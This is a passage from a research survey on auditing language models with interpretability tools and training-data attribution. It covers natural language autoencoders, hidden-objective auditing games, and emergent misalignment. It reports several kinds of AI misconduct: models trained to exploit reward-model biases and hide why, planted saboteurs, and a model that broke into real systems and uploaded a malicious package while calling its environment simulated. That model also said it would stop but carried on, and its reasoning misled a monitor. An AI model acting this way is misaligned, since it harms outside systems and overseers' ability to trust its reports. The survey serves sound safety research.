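- They compared tests with real use. The measured rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never voiced any suspicion. Only 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts showed awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
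- They steered the model with vectors from prompts that announced a test. Steering towards awareness raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.
- They had Claude make the prompts more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone who had just made it. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

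In the blackmail scenario, Claude stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because 50 random tokens could miss the short passage where it did so. However, descriptions at tokens right beside the statement did not show awareness either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model thinks it is in a test.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't accept that the checks show what that state is. A state that tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way to all three changes. Whether any such state amounts to a belief is a separate question.

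### Identifying a state or explaining it?

Their objection to the method as a whole is that a text can be sufficient to rebuild a state without correctly describing what the state does. The reward depends on how close the reconstructor's estimate is to the true activation, not on whether the text is true. Suppose a description contains the claim that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor to identify the state, deleting the second doesn't lower the reward, and replacing it with a false claim lowers the reward only if the new wording makes the estimate less accurate.

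Šekrst and Geld find support for this in one of the developers' experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, which suggests that reconstruction favours true claims to some degree. But deleting a false claim related to the text also did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, as we would expect if claims help by being close to the right topic. All the claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing with that text.

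The "mouse" experiment partly answers the objection, because the researchers confirmed the description by its effect on the model's behaviour rather than by its reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld agree, and suggest making such checks routine. They would edit a claim about a state's role and see whether the reconstruction changes. The claim is unsupported if nothing changes. Otherwise, they would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and test whether it behaves as the claim implies. They would also separate claims that identify a state from claims about its purpose, and mark untested claims about purpose as hypotheses.

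The developers tell users to treat descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is hardest to follow where it matters most. Researchers can check a description of a model organism's hidden goal against the goal its makers planted, but they have no such record for a model in ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld also criticise the announcement's claim to turn Claude's "thoughts" into text, because readers who see only the announcement may mistake the descriptions for testimony.

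### Good reconstructions from false text

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how far accurate reconstruction depends on true statements. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual warm start and one that learned from summaries Claude had written with instructions to make every statement false. For example, Claude's summary of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles said that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in both NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new texts. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the text, since nobody knows for certain what the model was computing.

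| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false text ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA's statements less plausible.

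A few true details may have been enough. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the last paragraph of the usual summaries reached an FVE of 0.67. Or the false statements may have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn. For instance, if texts about textiles always led to false claims about Portugal, the word "Portugal" would help identify a text about textiles.

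Reinforcement learning did remove text that carried no information. When every warm-start summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12% of training. It was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the activation can still help the reconstructor.

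Zhang and Turner used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard set-up. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more truthful. The text supported 64% of its claims about general themes, 28% of those about named people and things, and 24% of those about specific details. Yet its FVE was only 0.61, lower than either Qwen NLA's. FVE is therefore a poor guide to truthfulness across models as well as within one.

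The problem also affects the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the NLAs' claims. The descriptions were still informative enough that a judge who saw only a description, not the text, could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. In one example, a singer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell in the source but "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" in the description. Both names are wrong, but they resemble the real one, which suggests how a false detail can help the reconstructor.

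Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved.

### Can better training help?

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which can fail to credit useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows it down to left or right is informative, but the average of those two directions is zero, the same as the average of all four. The reconstructor therefore can't make a better guess, and the verbalizer gets no extra reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If that copy lies between up and right, the description helps by ruling out up. Flow-NLA kept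 most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims, though its reward still does not require claims to be true.

A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model check claims against the text during the last 50 steps of training, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The checking model can check only claims about the text, not claims about the reasoning of the model being explained.

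Bazzani and Mossing also examined what descriptions add to the prompt. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. This suggests that Qwen's activations contain inferences that it cannot readily report. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the text contained the clues, and the verbalizer may have done some of the inferring.

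*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports stronger evidence that NLA descriptions capture information beyond the prompt. It applies an NLA to the difference between the activations of a secret-keeping model and those of the original model, which should cancel out much of what the two share, including information about the prompt. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the secret-keeping models. For ordinary activations, though, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Anurin's finding that the released NLAs mostly summarise the input. One model's reconstructor could even use descriptions written for another model's activations, though less accurately.

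Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an oracle's answer, because the oracle can guess from the question. They also prefer an NLA to asking the target directly whether it is in a test, since the target could reconsider the whole conversation or answer dishonestly. They concede that the verbalizer is a black box and may infer things the activation does not contain. It may also miss information that a model cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. They trust themes more than details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens more than isolated ones.

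These rules are hard to apply widely because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of many neighbouring activations instead. This made invented facts easier to detect, because the signal was present throughout the invented passage, but it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at the start of the reply.

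Better training did not help with some questions. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the square had caused the error, and the researchers checked the judge's answer by removing the square and asking Qwen again. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the new designs raised it much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a study in which NLA descriptions were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

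## Which finds a hidden fault, the model's internals or its training data?

To compare methods of investigation, researchers use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In a blind auditing game, one team plants the flaw and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known game of this kind, which Sam Marks and his colleagues ran. Three of the four auditing teams could search the model's training data as well as study the model.

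### A model that plays to its grader

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second network that learns to imitate human judgements and scores the chatbot's answers. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can earn high scores by exploiting them. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. One gave higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for omelettes, and another gave lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

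The researchers trained the flaw into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. First, they trained it on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that found the 52 biases in all reward models. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and never to admit why, keeping the other five for testing. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit. Since nothing links the 52 behaviours except the belief that reward models score them highly, the researchers concluded that the model had learned to pursue high scores in general.

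The auditors first investigated freely. The organisers then told them one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its underlying cause and any other behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to say that the model was exploiting errors in reward models, and to list the biases. Three teams won, and the fourth, the only one without the training data, did not.

The teams collected odd answers in conversation and asked the model to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the opening of a private-looking note for the model to continue, and the continuation sometimes showed that the model was avoiding any mention of reward models. But the breakthrough came from finding the small set of training documents about the biases. A team could then read the biases listed there, or ask the model for all the information it could give about them.

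One researcher on the best-performing team used the model's internals to find the training documents about reward-model biases in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features that became active. One of these features was most active on those documents.

### Reading the model or searching the data?

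The researchers first thought they had extracted something the model knew but would not say. Then they noticed a simpler explanation: the prompt and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways. To test this, they ran the same sentence as a query in semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to the query. It found the documents just as well without using the audited model.

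Semantic search did worse when auditors started from a symptom. Searching the training data for something like the chocolate omelette finds other recipes. Inside the model, the features active while it wrote the recipe included some for reward-model biases, as well as the expected ones for cooking. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and confirmed that these features caused the model to add the chocolate, even though the biases shared no vocabulary with the recipe.

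The losing team's failure doesn't show that training data matters more than internals. The organisers varied the teams' access to the model as well as to the data, and with only four teams, a single failure has several possible explanations. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The winning method also used both sources, since the researcher recognised the crucial feature by reading the training documents that activated it.

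Human auditors can play the game only once before they know the answer, whereas AI agents can start afresh each time. Later in 2025, Anthropic built an agent that could chat with the model, search its data and use interpretability tools, and it won 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. The developers had used this game to improve the agent, so its success rate elsewhere could be lower.

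The SAE's usefulness also depended on its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents in that earlier work could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the fictional study. An SAE may therefore work partly as an index to its training data. If so, it would be of little use for finding a fault that no document in that data describes.

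### The same game without the data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then designed a test without this overlap. They trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on generic data that did not mention the study. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had not learned about the published game. It could talk to the audited model and use the SAE, the NLA and a search of the training data, in combinations that varied between runs. A run succeeded if the final report established that the audited model had learned of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

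According to Anthropic's announcement, agents without any training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the response, and found descriptions of the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting this quirk to the others.

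The results changed when the agent could search the data:

| Training data available | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Raised success from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining text only | No benefit, since search alone did well | No reliable improvement |
| All stages of training | Raised success | No reliable improvement |

Agents with only the pretraining text did better than agents with all the training data. The documents about the study were in the pretraining text, where a search for "reward model" found them almost immediately. Agents with all the data did worse because they assumed that the fault came from a later stage of training and mostly searched the data from that stage.

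Even with a success rate of 12–15%, most runs failed. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 75% of the time, but someone would then have to recognise the right report among the ten. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a quirk they had already noticed to its cause.

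The test did not fully remove the influence of the training data either. Like other NLAs, this one started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its descriptions may draw on what it had already learned about the fictional study as well as on the activation. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to find the fault, because a developer can always make such a copy, but it matters more if the description is supposed to show what the model was representing as it wrote the recipe.

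The auditors also benefited from earlier knowledge of where to look. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but never reward models. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar problem in models trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, their NLA revealed the secret more reliably from early layers than from the layer it had been trained on. Giving the NLA activations from 28 layers at once improved the results for these words and produced similar or better results on their other tests, so auditors may not always have to guess the right layer.

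### Do internals help with other secrets?

All these results concern one model with an unusual secret that its makers had described in documents. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of 56 models, which they made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained every model not to disclose its behaviour, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others.

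An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue.

The tools that read or changed internals helped mainly with the document-trained models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on the conversation-trained models. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best, while SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the target towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%.

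*AuditBench* did not include a search of the training data, so it compares internals only with behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that simple interpretability methods can reveal the fine-tuning data of some document-trained models. The model in the earlier game, which flattered reward models, also learned about the biases from documents, so its fault may have been easier to find from its internals than one that a model picks up in another way.

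Part of the difficulty lies with the investigating agent. Some tools produced accurate clues when the researchers tested them separately, but did not help the agent. It sometimes used them too little, could not tell useful output from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from the evidence. A better agent might learn more from the same internals.

Some faults can be found without examining the model's internals or its training data. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. A human auditor classified all five correctly within two hours by reading transcripts of automated tests. The automated auditor's own summary identified only one of the saboteurs, because it missed clear evidence in single transcripts among thousands. But the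 researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

### From Russian replies to faulty examples

Nobody had planted the fault that made the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English prompts in another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

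In each of five transcripts where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the NLA's descriptions referred to the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not just mentioning languages at random. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken slight and misleading cues as evidence that the user's first language was not English.

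From this, the researchers inferred what kind of training example could have caused the fault. Someone might have translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for signs of a user's "real" language and reply in it. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

The researchers used the model's internals to work out what to look for, then confirmed that it was in the training data. They did not report a comparison with an investigation that used the data alone. Someone might also have found the faulty examples by searching for English prompts with foreign-language responses. The NLA added a reason to suspect translated prompts in particular, and an explanation of how such examples could make the model reply in Russian to someone who had written only in English.

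The training data is the better place to start when an auditor can guess what the responsible examples contain. A search is quick, and anyone can read the documents it finds. But outsiders seldom have the data, and a developer may have too much of it to search without a good hypothesis. Reading the examples may not help if their content looks unrelated to the fault, as with the lists of numbers in subliminal learning.

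The developer always has the internals, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. The internals are also specific to the run in which something went wrong. In another test of Opus 4.6, a user asked it to solve a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. It is hard to know what to search for in the training data to explain this.

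The NLA's descriptions suggested the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account, with a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92". Descriptions mentioning deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers thought it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive the user. This explains how the model reached its answer during the run, but not which training examples led it to favor its own arithmetic over the tool's result.

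### What did Claude know about its targets?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Each model was doing a security exercise to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

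Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic took such statements as evidence of what the models believed. By September, it thought this claim was too strong, mostly because of further tests of the model's behaviour. When the researchers showed the tool outputs from the incident to other copies of Mythos 5, one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only 1% of its actions.

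The researchers also added signs that the systems were real and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

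Neither experiment shows what the model represented during the incident, so the researchers examined its activations. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text suggested this. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

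Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, but weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The readings are hard to interpret. One description mentioned that a real checkout page had loaded. The page was real, so the activation may have carried information about the page even if the model had not concluded that it was on the real internet.

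Anthropic raises a similar doubt about the model's answers to later questions. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, repeated NLA readings showed signs of rationalisation, such as a reference to "building a justification for continuing". The NLA may only have summarised the text, since the model was writing an argument that would justify continuing.

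The researchers asked an unreleased research model involved in another incident whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 210 answers, the model said that it would not, but then carried on with the task. The NLA showed stable signs of rationalisation in only 10 of these, and no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. In the incident itself, the researchers found such signs at only one point, and they found no evidence that the model secretly believed its environment was real.

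Anthropic trusts a model's written reasoning and answers more than readings of its internals, because researchers have more experience interpreting what a model writes. But the written reasoning could also mislead. One automated monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

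The training data did not settle the matter either. Anthropic used language models to review episodes from reinforcement learning, in which Claude models attempt tasks and receive rewards. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2–4% of episodes for the models examined. If the rewards had encouraged this reasoning, it would be expected to become more common as training went on, but it did not. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning, correctly, that its environment was simulated. Anthropic suggests that such training may make models more likely to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, but it did not find a single root cause.

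Changing the training was more informative. The researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with more tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model earned a reward on them only by accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, biased reasoning averaged about 5.2 in the starting copy, 2.8 after this training and 4.1 in the released Mythos 5.

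Anthropic left early versions of such tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. It now thinks this was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Part of the cause may therefore have been missing examples, which a search of the training data can't find.

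## Can a mechanism be traced back to the data that produced it?

Anthropic found the faulty translations by reading descriptions of the model's activations and guessing what to search for. Other researchers instead calculate how much each training example affected a chosen part of the model.

Knowing how a mechanism works does not explain why training produced it. For instance, we know how two attention heads predict "Sally" after "Aunt" by copying from earlier text. But copying improves predictions in novels, source code and tables, so we can't tell from the circuit which of them led the model to learn it. Ordinary training data attribution doesn't identify the source either, because a training example's effect on an output may pass through any part of the network.

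### Which text builds an induction head?

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, make two changes to the influence-function formula. They replace the test loss with a measure $f$ of how well one component does its job, and they take gradients only with respect to that component's weights, $\theta_c$:

$$\text{influence}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_c} f^\top\, H_c^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_c}\mathcal{L}(z).$$

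A positive score means that giving training example $z$ more weight should strengthen the component. The researchers measure $f$ for an induction head by feeding the model a block of random tokens twice and adding up how much the head's output raises the logits of the tokens it should copy. Because the tokens are random, a high value of $f$ can't come from memorised phrases.

They tested the scores on four Pythia models, which have between 14 and 160 million parameters and whose training data is public. Scoring the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they scored only the data from the period in which the head forms. For the smallest model, they scored about a million text sequences and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. They then repeated that part of the training, either ignoring the selected sequences or inserting extra copies of them. Ignoring them delayed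 or weakened the head, and extra copies made it form sooner. Doing the same with an equal number of random sequences had a negligible effect. The results for previous-token heads were similar.

Many of the highest-scoring sequences were extremely repetitive, including XML files with near-identical blocks, LaTeX formulas, database rows, and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". But repetition doesn't fully explain the effect. Text matched for subject area, with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, helped the head less than the sequences the method chose.

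The researchers also had a language model extract patterns from the top 2,000 sequences and write programs that generate similar text. They measured the share of the head's attention that went to the correct earlier token. Compared with normal training, the synthetic text raised this score from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. The relative gains across the four models were between 10% and 16%. Patterns from the 14-million-parameter model helped the 160-million-parameter model more than its own patterns did (9.8% compared with 2.6%).

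These examples affect how quickly the head forms more than whether it forms. The head eventually reached a similar strength with or without them, and it kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the sequences in part of the period. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had similarly reported that no small set of examples was critical for learning the concepts that probes detect in hidden layers.

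The interventions also changed in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions. Chen and colleagues measured it by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token with its average loss on the first 50. Data that strengthened the induction head improved this ability, and removing that data made it worse. They call this causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. The experiment shows that the data affected both, but it can't show how much of the improvement came through the heads, because repetitive text may also teach other components to use context. They accept that a hidden common cause is possible.

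The formula also leaves out indirect effects. An example may help an induction head by strengthening the previous-token head it relies on. In the largest Pythia model, some induction heads weakened after an intervention while others strengthened, so the score for one head may be a poor measure of the whole mechanism.

Restricting the calculation to one component takes less computation than applying ordinary influence functions to the full model, but tracing in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 still took 384 hours of computing on A100 chips. The top examples there were repetitions of a less literal kind, such as lists of search phrases about chewable tablets, but nobody retrained that model to check them.

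### What if no one knows the component?

Mechanistic Data Attribution requires a known component with a known job, and for a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, researchers may have neither. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use a simple formula as a stand-in for the mechanism. They recorded 75 SAE features in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on thousands of prompts, and fitted a linear model that predicts the log-probability of the reply "I can't". If $X$ holds the features' activations and $Y$ the log-probabilities, the features' coefficients are

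$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients from becoming too large. The researchers then simulate one training step on a single example and calculate how each coefficient changes.

A coefficient can change because the log-probability changes or because the activation does. Suppose there is only one feature and one prompt, and ignore $\lambda$, so that $W = Y/X$. With an activation of 2 and a log-probability of −4, the coefficient is −2. If a training step raises the log-probability to −3, the coefficient rises to −1.5 and the model has become more likely to refuse. If the step instead raises only the activation, to 2.5, the coefficient still rises, to −1.6, but the model is no more likely to refuse.

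This kind of analysis can reveal side effects of training. One example taught the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes. It also strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link between refusal and a feature for copyright.

But the stand-in is not very accurate. It predicted refusals correctly for 64–70% of new prompts, 1.6 to 13.9 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Explaining its coefficients may therefore miss much of what the model does.

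The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, with and without those that seemed to affect the wrong features. Removing examples that human reviewers had confirmed as misdirected raised accuracy on a 200-prompt test from 79.5% to 84.0%, a difference of nine answers. The model had scored 85.0% before fine-tuning. Habibi and colleagues note that they did not compare this with removing random examples. They also did not compare their method with ordinary influence functions, so its relative accuracy and computing requirements are unknown.

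### Why did bad car advice lead to bank robbery?

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned on code with deliberate security flaws, gave malicious advice and argued for enslaving humans when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect.

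To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents. They compared each latent's average activation on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, before and after fine-tuning. They steered the model with the 1,000 latents whose activation had increased most, and picked out the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. Several of these were persona features, which represent a kind of character. Adding the strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

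This suggests that the flawed advice strengthened a general character the model could already represent, one that also recommends robbery. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the chains of thought of some reasoning models that had received rewards for wrong answers. About 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

Someone who read only the training data would have found bad car advice and had little reason to expect the model to give advice about robbing banks. The activations showed what the model had generalised, and the toxic persona feature sometimes indicated misalignment before behavioural tests did. However, the feature could not show which training examples had strengthened it.

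### Can persona vectors flag data before training?

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to measure such characters without an SAE. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. It produces the vector $v$ by subtracting one group's average activation from another's.

A developer can use this vector to screen data before fine-tuning. Let $a(x,y)$ be the average activation when the model reads prompt $x$ with the training response $y$, and let $y'$ be the response the model would have written itself. The projection difference is

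$$v \cdot \big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big].$$

Suppose $v$ is (1, 0) and represents "evil". If the training response gives an activation of (3, 1) and the model's own response gives (1, 2), the projection difference is 3 − 1 = 2, so training on this example should push the model towards the trait. If the model's own response also had a first entry of 3, the difference would be 0, because the model already answers that way. The vector filter, a method that needs less compute, uses only $v \cdot a(x,y)$ and would give 3 in both cases. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the projection difference catches problems that ordinary filters based on language models miss.

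*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) connects these scores to influence functions. The method keeps the usual formula but replaces the test loss with the activation along a chosen direction, such as a persona vector. An ordinary influence function measures how examples affected a particular string of words, so it may pick examples that share only incidental details with that string. For one answer about violent revenge, its top examples concerned tax relief and food, while those found by Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

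Kowal and colleagues also show that the projection difference is a rough approximation to Concept Influence. The approximation comes from treating the Hessian as the identity matrix, ignoring how the activations depend on the weights, and replacing the loss gradient with the difference between the two responses' activations.

The experiments used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. Removing the highest-ranked examples and fine-tuning the model again reduced unwanted traits more when the examples were ranked by Concept Influence than by ordinary influence functions. Training only on the highest-ranked examples strengthened those traits. For insecure code, the full dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, while a small selection gave one about ten times as high.

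Concept Influence took as long as ordinary influence functions, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting time spent on the Hessian. The projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57. These two faster methods worked well when the flawed data resembled the trait, as with offensive opinions. They were less reliable when the flawed data was wrong answers to school mathematics problems, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

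On a set of human-written conversations, the vector filter did best. Training on only the 5% of the data it ranked safest reduced the "evil" score from about 2.3 to 0.8, and the model followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data. At very small fractions of the data, Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions, though the difference was within the margin of error.

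### Tracing a fault that nobody planted

Most of these tests used deliberately flawed data, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in April 2026, studies a fault that arose during the normal training of OLMo 2 7B. After a training stage that used pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the model began to comply with some harmful requests that came with an instruction about format. For example, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95% of attempts when the user added "(no more than 50 words)".

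The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the earlier model refused and the later model complied. They ran both responses through the earlier model, subtracted the activations and averaged the differences to get one vector. Adding this vector to the earlier model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the format instruction was present. They scored each of the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference in activations between its preferred and rejected responses matched the vector's direction.

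Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating this stage of training reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than either a language model that judged toxicity or a gradient-based approximation to influence functions achieved. Both alternatives did better when far fewer pairs were removed. Scoring the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge, but the $30 excludes the cost of building the vector.

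In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Swapping the labels on the top pairs reduced the behaviour by 78%. A search for harmful requests would have returned these pairs along with pairs in which the refusal was correctly labelled as preferred. The vector separated the two kinds, but it was still necessary to examine the data to see that the labels were wrong.

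### When filtering does not work

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee first tried several methods on emergent misalignment. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the half of the data it ranked highest and trained a model on the rest.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers |
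|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during training | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model that reads the text | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Influence functions did only slightly better than chance, while a probe removed most of the misalignment. But the best method did not use the model's internals. Reading the data may be enough if the flaw is visible in the text and someone knows what to look for.

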